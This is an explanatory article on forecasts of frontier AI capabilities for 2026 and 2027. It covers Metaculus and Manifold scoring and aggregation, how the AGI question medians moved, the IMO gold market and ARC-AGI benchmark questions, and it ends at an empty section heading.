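# Predictions of frontier AI capabilities for 2026 and 2027: forecasting platforms, expert panels, trend projections and scenarios

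## How a dated forecast is made, combined and scored

Frontier AI systems are the most capable AI models of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them. Since about 2020, forecasting websites, expert panels, research institutes and scenario writers have published predictions of what these systems could do by 2026 and 2027. Some predictions give a number, such as a score on a mathematics test, and others give a date, most often for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but it roughly means an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Many predictions come with a probability, which makes them harder to check than a plain statement that something will happen.

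### Probabilities, dates and resolution criteria

A probability forecast gives an event a number between 0% and 100%, such as a 70% chance that some model passes a given test before 2027. If no model passes, the forecaster may still have been right, because a 70% forecast allows for failure three times in ten. The usual check is calibration, which means that over many forecasts, events rated at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The forecasting website Metaculus reports in *Less Noise, More Truth* that its combined forecasts meet this standard. Calibration is not enough, though. Someone who knows that about 30% of a site's questions end in Yes could answer 30% to all of them and be well calibrated, but those forecasts would not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

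To forecast a date, a forecaster spreads probability over all the possible dates. The usual summary is the median, which is the date with a 50% chance that the event comes earlier, and the two quartiles, which are the dates with a 25% and a 75% chance. By mid-2026, about 1,800 Metaculus users had forecast when developers would announce the first "weakly general" AI system, the site's term for one that passes a set list of tests. Their median was 3 September 2027, with quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The later quartile is 26 months from the median and the earlier one less than 12. Date forecasts for new technology are often skewed this way, because an event can't happen before the forecast is made but can slip by decades.

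A forecast can be scored only if people can later agree on what happened. Forecasting sites publish resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how a question is answered, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, includes older predictions that show why such rules are needed. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to score, but a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is not, because a program that did well on IQ tests and nothing else might or might not count. Open Philanthropy also admits that most of its own forecasts about grants are imprecise, because the factors that matter most are nearly impossible to specify precisely. Questions about AGI have the same problem.

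Even carefully worded questions sometimes can't be settled. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the facts remain unclear, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the wording does not cover them or a basic assumption no longer holds. Neither kind counts towards anyone's score. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the site's historical annulment rate at about 8%.

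### How Metaculus and Manifold combine forecasts

Metaculus's combined forecast, called the community prediction, is a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. The site keeps only each user's latest forecast and numbers these from the oldest (1) to the newest. Forecast number *n* gets a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest dozen carry about half the total weight, so a burst of new forecasts can move the result, but one extreme new forecast cannot. In an example from the site's guide, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, it falls to 50%, halfway between the other two.

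Stale forecasts weaken any such average. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argued that users could gain by copying the crowd's forecast on many questions without updating it later, which slows the crowd's response to news. Metaculus has since partly addressed this by withdrawing a forecast by default once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the user confirms it. It also hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts do not anchor the rest.

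Manifold reaches a probability by trading. Users receive 1,000 units of a play currency called mana and buy shares in outcomes. A YES share pays one mana if the answer is Yes and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks an event has a 60% chance therefore expects to profit by buying YES shares at 0.50 mana, and the purchase pushes the price up. The current price of a YES share is the market's probability.

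Other users may take the opposite side of a trade by posting offers at a chosen price. When there are none, an automated market maker does so, a program that always quotes a price. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, the program for yes/no markets opened after 15 March 2022 holds constant a weighted geometric mean of its two stocks of shares. With equal weights this amounts to keeping their product fixed. Suppose the program starts with 100 YES and 100 NO shares, which makes the price 50%:

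- A trader pays 20 mana for YES. The program turns the money into 20 shares of each type, and now holds 120 and 120.
- It hands over YES shares until the product of the two stocks is back at 10,000. That leaves it with 83.3 YES and 120 NO, and the trader with 36.7 YES.
- The new price is the NO stock divided by the total, 120/203.3, or 59%.

If the program had started with 1,000 shares of each type, the same 20 mana would have moved the price only to 51%. A price from a thinly funded market may therefore reflect the view of one or two people. Administrators resolve questions on Metaculus, whereas the creator of a Manifold market normally resolves it and may use personal judgement, though moderators can step in.

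### Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. An older version adds the squared errors for Yes and No, which doubles every score. The score for a set of questions is the average of the individual scores. *PredictaBoard* (2025), which tests how well language models' successes can be predicted, also uses this average.

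Two simple strategies give baselines for judging an average score. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Bosse and colleagues found that about 30% of yes/no questions on Metaculus resolve as Yes, so answering 30% to every question would score about 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The community prediction scored 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses the convention that higher is better and zero is perfect. The 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not. The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong. For a date question, Metaculus takes the logarithm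 of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true date, which rewards a narrow curve in the right place.

Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. For someone who believes an event has a 70% chance, stating 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.25, which is worse. A rule that awarded points equal to the probability given to the right answer would not be proper, because someone asked whether a die will show a six would score better on average by saying 5% than by saying one in six.

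A competition can create bad incentives even if it uses a proper scoring rule. Sempere and Lawsen showed that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. Average scores are therefore a poor way to rank forecasters who answered different sets of questions. Metaculus addresses this with a "peer score", which compares each forecaster only with others on the same question.

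A question such as "will this happen before 2027?" can resolve early only as Yes. Without a correction, a user could forecast nearly 100% at the start, drop to a low number near the end, and collect points either way. To prevent this, Metaculus averages scores over the question's whole scheduled life and enters zero for the days after an early resolution. A forecaster who correctly expected a fast result may therefore get a small score.

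### Why single questions and distant dates teach little

Each question has only one outcome, so Bosse and colleagues point out that it takes many questions to tell a sound 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by a Metaculus employee, compared a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, with rivals who made random errors. Over 50 questions, a rival who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still got the better score about 24% of the time. Over 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill reached statistical significance in fewer than half of the runs. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers with enough resources to pose 100 or more questions, all resolving within six to nine months, before identifying the best forecasters.

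The simulation assumed independent questions, but questions about AI are far from independent. One strong new model can settle a dozen of them in the same week. Twenty accurate forecasts of benchmark scores in one year may reflect a single correct judgment about the pace of progress.

Forecasters have little incentive to work on questions that are decades from being resolved. On Manifold, a trader certain that the answer is Yes could buy at 0.60 mana a share in late 2026 and receive one mana at the end of 2050, a return of about 2% a year. Manifold offers loans against such holdings, which helps somewhat. Website points are no better an incentive over that period. Open Philanthropy found that many long-range forecasting exercises seemed to have had no concrete plan for checking the results, and that as far as it could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known ones ever went back to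 check. Forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are more useful in this respect because the forecasters could expect to be judged on the outcome.

### The most likely year and the median year

The single most likely date is called the mode, and it can fall years before the median. The following distribution is a made-up example for an event that could happen in any year from 2026 on.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
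|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 12% | 55% |
| 2030 | 10% | 65% |
| 2031–2035 (4% a year) | 20% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

No single year is more likely than 2027, but the cumulative probability passes 50% only in 2029. A forecaster with these beliefs could call 2027 the most likely year and still give a 72% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of it. If 2027 ends without the event, that is only weak evidence against this forecaster. Compared with a sceptic who gave a 98% chance of no arrival by then, the result favours the sceptic by 98 to 72, or about 1.4 to 1. An arrival by the end of 2027 would favour the forecaster by 28 to 2, or 14 to 1.

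The distinction has caused confusion over AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median AGI forecasts of two of the scenario's authors at publication, 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the whole team regarded 2027 as the most likely year or close to it. Newspapers including *The Guardian* later compared the old most likely year with the output of a new model run with median settings, which made the authors' views seem to have changed more than they had.

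Scenario writers tend towards the mode because they have to tell one story. Picking the most likely next event at every step can leave out events that are unlikely at any one step but probable over the whole story. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance each month. The writer would never include it, although the chance of at least one such event over 24 months is 52%. Lifland thought that AI 2027 had probably come out too normal for this reason. Delays get left out in the same way. Each may be improbable, but a real project usually meets a few, so a story without any will tend to move faster than its author's median forecast.

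### Terms for measuring AI systems

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

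A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, which lets researchers compare models. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between models. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours, and its 80% time horizon is shorter.

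A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024 and announced its successor, o3, that December. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, OpenAI reported 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o, 74% for o1 and 97% for o3. Until then, developers had raised scores mainly by training larger models on more text. Now they could also add reinforcement learning or let a model reason for longer on each question. The gains came fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Forecasters who had extended the earlier trend now had to account for a second source of progress, on which they had only a few months of data.

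Some forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are easier to check than others. Crowd questions on sites such as Metaculus have written criteria and a daily record of how opinion changed. Panels of experts or practised forecasters answer a common list of questions, usually once, so their answers show what a chosen group believed on a given date. Trend projections extend a measured quantity, such as training compute or time horizon, and depend on the assumption that the trend holds. Scenarios rarely give a probability for each event, and without probabilities they can't be given a Brier score. Readers have to compare each date and quantity with what happened and judge how far the world is ahead of or behind the scenario.

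## How Metaculus's AGI dates moved as models improved

The most cited crowd forecasts of when AGI will arrive come from two Metaculus questions. Question 3479, opened in January 2020, is about the first "weakly general" AI system, and question 5121, opened that August, is about the first "general" one. Each requires the system to pass four tests, so one awkward test can make the forecast date later.

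### The tests in each question

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reprints the full rules of the weak question. A single system must do four things, all of them supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize. In a Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a long-running contest of this type.
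- Score at least 90% on a robust Winograd test, such as Winogrande. The problems ask what a pronoun refers to in sentences where grammar alone does not settle it.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from images of the pages. In 2016 this took a score of 600. The training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
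- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms, within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The game is hard for learning programs because it rarely rewards the player.

The system must also be "unified", to rule out a bundle of specialised programs. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects it sees while playing. A public demonstration settles the question, as does a "confident credible statement" by developers that an existing system could pass. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author vote. The answer is the date when someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, which may be long before the vote.

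The tests for general AI are harder. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a copy of the page from February 2026, and other descriptions of the question give these:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine.
- Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions.
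- Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields, now usually called MMLU, with at least 75% in every field, according to *Forecasting AGI*.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming tasks, at the first attempt.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that this definition is both too strict and too loose. The robot test could delay the answer until long after AI can do remote office work or help with research. But no test involves a long project or a new scientific idea, so a system could pass all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The weak question is also too loose in this way.

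### The falls of 2022 and 2023

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the weak AGI date was 2050 in early 2020, when only about 20 people were forecasting. By August it was 2032. By October 2021 it had moved later again, to 2047, as a commenter pointed out in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022). The commenter wondered whether this was because OpenAI had not announced a GPT-4.

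In April 2022 the date fell to 2036 and then, within days, to 2033. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, linked the fall to three pieces of news: the image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and the Chinchilla paper, which showed that developers had been training models inefficiently. Its author doubted that this news justified so large a change, because the past decade had produced four or five equally exciting results and this batch alone had halved the remaining time. The author also suspected that forecasters might be copying each other's alarm, since many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus also read the forum LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky had just published a very pessimistic essay.

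Other updates clearly followed from the question's rules. One forecaster had doubted that anyone would soon combine language and game playing in a single system, and moved from 2034 to 2026 after DeepMind's Gato did so in May 2022. A blogger recorded the forecast date for weakly general AI as November 2032 on 19 April and January 2029 on 19 June. Hadshar's report on a forecasting tournament gives medians of 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI, as of 31 October. *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) shows that by 9 December, nine days after the release of ChatGPT, the date for weakly general AI was 30 October 2027. The blogger thought that ChatGPT had not moved the date by much.

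GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Ten days later, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported that Metaculus forecasters expected weak AGI in a little over two years and general AGI in about ten. That spring, The Decoder reported Metaculus dates of January 2026 for weak AGI and October 2031 for general AGI. A year earlier, the dates had been October 2042 and mid-2057.

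Past revisions to a forecast are a poor guide to the next one, because forecasters who expect to favour an earlier date soon should move to it at once. A chart in Leong's post shows a line fitted to the forecast dates for general AI, which had been getting earlier by 5.5 years per calendar year. On that trend, the forecast date would match the current date on 9 October 2025, or on 31 October 2023 if the line were fitted only to forecasts since the start of 2022. Both days passed without general AI, and in late October 2025 the median forecast was June 2033.

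Metaculus users have also tried to predict such revisions. In Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), they predicted the AGI date that the platform's best forecasters would give two years later. When the question closed on 26 April 2022, the median answer was May 2035. Nine weeks later, the correct answer turned out to be June 2030.

### Readings before and after o3

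In mid-2024, a few months before o1, people discussing the two questions online quoted medians of 2027 and about 2032. The tables below give more exact readings, most of the later ones from saved copies of the Metaculus pages *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Each reading's date is the day someone saved or quoted the page, so the forecast may be slightly older.

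Weakly general AI (question 3479):

| Date of reading | Median | Quartiles | Time to median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | 30 years | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | 12 years | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | 26 years | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| 19 Apr 2022 | Nov 2032 | – | 10.6 years | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
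| 9 Dec 2022 | 30 Oct 2027 | – | 59 months | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
| Spring 2023 | Jan 2026 | – | about 33 months | The Decoder |
| 21 Dec 2024 | 11 Dec 2026 | 10 Sep 2025 – 5 Oct 2029 | 24 months | Metaculus |
| 26 Jun 2025 | 3 Feb 2027 | – | 19 months | Metaculus |
| 18 Jul 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 28 Dec 2025 – 9 May 2030 | 21 months | Metaculus |
| 31 Aug 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 | 9 Jan 2026 – 5 Jun 2030 | 20 months | Metaculus |
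| 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | – | 24 months | Metaculus |
| Feb 2026 | Feb 2028 | – | 24 months | Longterm Wiki |
| Mar 2026 | Apr 2028 | – | 25 months | Longterm Wiki |
| Mid-2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 23 Sep 2026 – 1 Nov 2029 | 13–14 months | Metaculus |

General AI (question 5121):

| Date of reading | Median | Quartiles | Time to median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | mid-2057 | – | 35 years | The Decoder |
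| 31 Oct 2022 | 2040 | – | 17–18 years | Hadshar |
| Spring 2023 | Oct 2031 | – | 8.5 years | The Decoder |
| 22 Feb 2025 | 4 Apr 2030 | 10 Oct 2026 – 18 Apr 2038 | 5.1 years | Metaculus |
| 26 Jun 2025 | Jul 2033 | – | 8.0 years | Metaculus |
| 9 Aug 2025 | Jul 2032 | 28 Nov 2027 – Dec 2041 | 6.9 years | Metaculus |
| 30 Oct 2025 | Jun 2033 | 13 Oct 2028 – Jun 2045 | 7.6 years | Metaculus |
| 26 Feb 2026 | Apr 2033 | – | 7.1 years | Longterm Wiki |
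| 15 Mar 2026 | Sep 2032 | – | 6.5 years | Longterm Wiki |
| Mid-2026 | 8 Nov 2030 | 26 Mar 2028 – Oct 2036 | 4.3 years | Metaculus |

On 21 December 2024, the day after OpenAI announced o3, Metaculus's median date for weak AGI was late 2026, close to the 2027 date that people had quoted before o1. Reasoning models did not cause a drop in the median like those of 2022.

In the tables, the median date for weak AGI was earliest in spring 2023, and the median date for general AGI was earliest in February 2025. Both medians were later in mid-2026, but the time left until them was shorter than at any earlier reading in either table.

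### Why the weak date moved later in 2025

In the roughly 15 months between 21 December 2024 and March 2026, Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later. It was 24 months away at the start and 25 at the end, although models improved a great deal in between.

Much of this drift is automatic. When an expected event has not happened, forecasters have to drop the dates that have passed and spread the probability over those that remain. In December 2024 the crowd gave a 25% chance of weakly general AI by 10 September 2025. Once that day had passed, 75% of the original probability was left. The new median would be the date when the old curve reached 62.5%, which is 25% plus half of the remaining 75%. The old curve reached 50% in December 2026 and 75% in October 2029. Assuming a constant monthly chance between those dates, it reached 62.5% around February 2028.

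Someone who kept the December view and learned only that AGI had not yet arrived would therefore have moved their median 14 months later. By the end of August 2025, the crowd's median had moved only four months later, to April 2027. The same calculation for mid-March 2026 gives October 2028, while the crowd's median was April 2028. The comparison is rough because different people were forecasting at each date, but it suggests that news about AI kept moving the median earlier while the passage of time moved it later by slightly more. For mid-2026, the calculation gives early 2029, but the crowd's median was September 2027, so something that spring must have impressed forecasters.

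The general date moved from April 2030 to July 2033 between 22 February and 26 June 2025, which the calculation does not explain. In those four months, only enough probability can have expired to move the median by roughly half a year. Some forecasters presumably changed their minds, but a change in who was forecasting could also have moved the date. The number of forecasters rose from 1,499 in February to 1,741 in August. Under the recency weights described in the previous section, the newest 60 or so out of 1,800 forecasters carry more than half of the total weight, so a few dozen newcomers can shift the median by years even if no one else changes their forecast.

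### Tests that no laboratory has a reason to run

The Loebner contest no longer exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a LessWrong post from May 2023, reconstructs its format from archived pages. In the 2018 finals, four judges each spent four 25-minute rounds questioning one program and one person, and a program had to fool half of the judges to win silver. The post ranks this as the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one with an opponent, a judge who can keep pressing on any weakness they find. Metaculus's administrators have said they read the rule as requiring reasonably well-informed judges.

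Being clever does little to help a machine pass. The creator of the program that won bronze in 2018 noted that a machine that knows the exact population of Norway looks less human. A judge can also ask about a topic that commercial chatbots refuse to discuss, such as how to make a chemical weapon, and the refusal reveals that it is a machine. To build a model that passes, a company would have to train it to hide its knowledge and pretend to be a person. According to the LessWrong post, a specially trained model could learn this easily enough, but it is not something a company can sell.

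Related Metaculus questions have been hard to resolve for the same reason. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as "ambiguous" in March 2025. *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* closed with a crowd forecast of 60% and was still unresolved in December 2024.

The training data pose a different problem. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, but outsiders can't check because developers rarely disclose their training data. A company could avoid this problem by training a model without SAT exams, but it would gain little by doing so.

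These obstacles help explain why the date is late compared with what models can do. They explain less of the movement in 2025, because the rules and the secrecy were the same in 2022, when the date was moving earlier quickly. They may have had some gradual effect, since each new model that goes untested makes it look less likely that anybody will run the tests. But if lack of interest were the main obstacle, better models would hardly move the date, and it came seven months closer between March and mid-2026. The rules also accept a developer's statement, so a company would not have to stage the contest, which further weakens this explanation.

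### Have models already passed three of the four?

In April 2022 Ryan Carey, a commenter on the *6 Year Decrease* post, described the four tasks as almost solved. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick said in February 2026 that GPT-3 had passed the Winograd test, GPT-4 the SAT, and GPT-4.5 a test equivalent to the Loebner one. That would leave only the Atari game.

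Taken literally, the rules do not support this. Mollick's list names three different models, and the question requires one. That objection is mostly formal, since newer models can generally do what older ones could, but the individual claims have gaps too:

- GPT-4.5's well-known success in a Turing test came from five-minute conversations with students and online workers. The Loebner finals gave each judge 100 minutes in total.
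- OpenAI reported about 78% for GPT-3 on Winogrande and about 88% for GPT-4. The threshold is 90%.
- GPT-4's SAT score was high enough, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it met the limit of ten exams.

Mollick is right on the broader point that language, common sense and school mathematics are no longer obstacles. The Winograd gap is small, and models have improved greatly since GPT-4. The remaining obstacles are an unusual video game and whether three officials would accept the evidence for the other requirements. Manifold traders have argued about the same issues in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market opened when Metaculus's median was 18 October 2025. One trader bet on No because of Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified" requirement. Another refused to bet because the market's creator had left the answer to agreement among "industry experts".

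Montezuma's Revenge has attracted little attention. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a stricter limit of 30 minutes of play. It was still open in November 2025, with 62 forecasters and a median forecast of April 2026.

### The headline and the rules

Critics have long suspected that many users forecast "AGI" as they imagine it, without thinking about the questions' criteria, such as SAT exams and model cars. Other Metaculus forecasts give this some support, because the crowd seemed to expect superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, before a general AI that can chat for two hours and build a model Ferrari. A separate question asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. In mid-2026 the median was 28.1 months. Adding this to the September 2027 date for weakly general AI gives January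 2030, ten months before the date for general AI. In October 2025 the same sum gave July 2030, almost three years before the date for general AI.

Medians of separate questions do not add up exactly, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question. But a commenter on Leong's post noticed the same inconsistency in 2023, so it is not short-lived. People who answered the superintelligence question may have been picturing a much more capable "weak AGI" than the rules describe.

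Other forecasts suggest that forecasters consider a question's resolution rules as well as its headline. In October 2025 the median for Metaculus's *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, four years before the median for its general AI question. Most of that gap probably reflects the general AI question's requirement that a robot assemble a model car, since language models are well suited to its question sets and programming problems.

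How much the headline contributed to the delay in 2025 is less clear. Both dates moved later in the first half of that year and moved earlier in spring 2026, although the tasks in the two questions, such as assembling a model car and playing an Atari game, have little in common. Forecasters may have been following general opinion about AI, or they may have reasonably judged that faster progress helps with every test.

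The choice of forecasters probably matters more than the wording of the question. 80,000 Hours suspects that the people who answer these questions are unusually interested in AI, and the tournament in Hadshar's report allows a rare comparison with other forecasters. Its participants forecast an "advanced AI" with nearly the same tests as Metaculus's general AI, except that Montezuma's Revenge replaced the robot, which probably made the task easier. On 31 October 2022 the tournament's superforecasters, who had excellent records on shorter-range questions, had a median of 2060. The median was 2046 for its experts and 2040 for Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a later panel run by the same institute, whose experts have a median of 2050 for AGI, provided that it arrives at all. These dates may be too late, because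 80,000 Hours notes that events have already disproved some of the superforecasters' 2022 predictions about growth in training compute.

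## Questions that close by the end of 2027 and how precisely they resolve

Metaculus's two AGI questions could stay open for decades, partly because nobody may ever run the tests they require. Many other AI questions close in the next year or so and concern a single benchmark, contest or event. Forecasters have argued over what many of these mean, even though they should be easier to settle. Readers would learn very little about AI from some of the clearest questions, whatever the answer.

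### What makes a question worth following

Before paying attention to a forecast, a reader can check the question behind it in five ways:

- Would two honest judges agree on the answer? They should reach the same one if they have the same facts and the same resolution criteria.
- Will anyone run the measurement? A yearly contest takes place anyway, but a special test needs someone to pay for it.
- Will the evidence be public? Companies rarely disclose the training compute of their models, for example, and a victim may hide a theft.
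- Will the benchmark still separate models at closing, or will it be saturated by then?
- Do people with rival views of AI give different odds? If they all expect the same answer, getting it will not settle anything between them.

Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to a fast view, on which AI will do most AI research within a few years, and 80% to a slow view. An outcome with a 50% chance on the fast view and a 5% chance on the slow one is ten times as likely on the fast view. If it happens, the reader's odds on the fast view should rise tenfold, from 1:4 to 10:4, which raises its probability from 20% to about 71%. The table adds two other hypothetical questions for the same reader.

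| Chance of Yes on the fast view | Chance of Yes on the slow view | Belief in the fast view after Yes | Belief in the fast view after No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 71% | 19.7% |
| 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |

If the chances were 2% and 0.2%, a Yes would be as informative as in the main example, but the reader should expect one only about once in 180 such questions, and the usual No would be almost uninformative. If the chances were 95% and 90%, the answer would probably be Yes, and the reader would learn much only from a No.

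### The Olympiad gold market

For most questions, readers have to guess what each side would have forecast. One exception is a disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on AI safety. They had debated whether AI would improve gradually, as Christiano expected, or in sudden jumps. One of their test cases was the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six hard problems for the best school students.

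Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes forecasts by Christiano and Yudkowsky. In February 2022 Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would solve its hardest problem, and perhaps 8% that one would win gold. Yudkowsky had given at least a 16% chance that an AI would meet the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed test of whether an AI can win gold. When he learned that the challenge required developers to release the AI as open source before the contest, he called this a foolish obstacle and changed his forecast to be about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

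Requiring an AI built before the contest is different from requiring a capability that exists by December. The difference became important in early 2025, when OpenAI was about to release o3-mini and the market stood a little above 80%. One trader argued that a new model's gold-level score on the 2024 problems should count if the model had never seen them. Another, who bet 10,000 mana on NO, replied that the AI had to exist before the contest. A third pointed out that any later model could have learned the published solutions in training.

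The market's rules did not settle this. The market would resolve Yes if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Christiano ended the argument by ruling in the discussion that only the 2025 contest now mattered and that the AI had to exist before it. If both men had been unavailable or had changed their minds, traders would have had no other authority to turn to.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a system had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold. That meant Yes by Christiano's standard, and Manifold resolved the market on 9 December.

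Apart from the dispute over dates, this was a good question because the contest happens every year with new problems and its organisers publish the score needed for gold. The two forecasts also provide real numbers for the calculation above. Gold was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view (16% against 8%), so a reader who gave that view a 20% chance should have raised it to at least 33% after a Yes, but lowered it only to about 19% after a No.

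The result was weaker evidence on the main question the two had been debating, whether progress comes in jumps. A DeepMind system had already come within one point of gold in July 2024, so the final step was small. Gold by 2025 shows that progress was faster than Christiano expected, but not that it came in a jump.

### Which ARC-AGI-2 score counts?

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Anyone can download the public set. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set. It keeps a private set for the final ranking in its yearly contest, in which programs must run on a small computing budget.

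One Metaculus question is about the highest ARC-AGI-2 score achieved before 2027. Its scale starts at 54%, the record at the end of 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think raised the record to 84.6% in February 2026. The median of 724 forecasters was 91.4% on 20 March, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. By mid-2026, the median on Metaculus had risen to 96.5%, with quartiles of 94.4% and 98.3%, and 755 people had taken part. The question stays open until the end of December.

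A title about "the highest score" leaves room for argument over which scores count. In early 2026 the startup Confluence Labs reported 97.9% on the public set of ARC-AGI-2. Traders in Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, which had an April deadline, discussed whether that was enough or they should wait for a formal run on the private set. They also disagreed about whether to count scores that relied on software a company had built around a model specifically for these puzzles. In late February, Manifold traders put the chance of passing 90% in time at only 20%. Metaculus's March median was well below 97.9%, so its forecasters apparently did not expect a score on the public set to count.

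The official ranking still leaves some doubt because ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and results marked "preview" are unofficial. A very expensive run could therefore set a record without appearing there.

ARC Prize announced the results of its yearly contest on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner scored 91.25% on the private set and that four teams passed 85%, and it calls the benchmark effectively saturated. The results show that even systems using relatively little computing power now solve most of the puzzles, but they do not settle the Metaculus question, because large commercial models can use far more computing power than contest entries.

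The Metaculus question was therefore most useful in January and early February, when someone who expected AI progress to slow could have forecast 70% and someone who expected it to continue quickly could have forecast 95%. After Gemini's result, both had to forecast at least 84.6%. The difference between a final answer of 95% and one of 98% will be almost no help in judging how capable AI has become.

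Questions about the successor, ARC-AGI-3, have to be even more specific. The benchmark puts AI agents in interactive environments without telling them the rules or the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next, but 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard setup. Faisal gives 97.5% and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If a question doesn't specify the setup, two honest judges could use scores that differ by about 30 points for Astra and 50 for Argon.

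### Titles and rules that gave different answers

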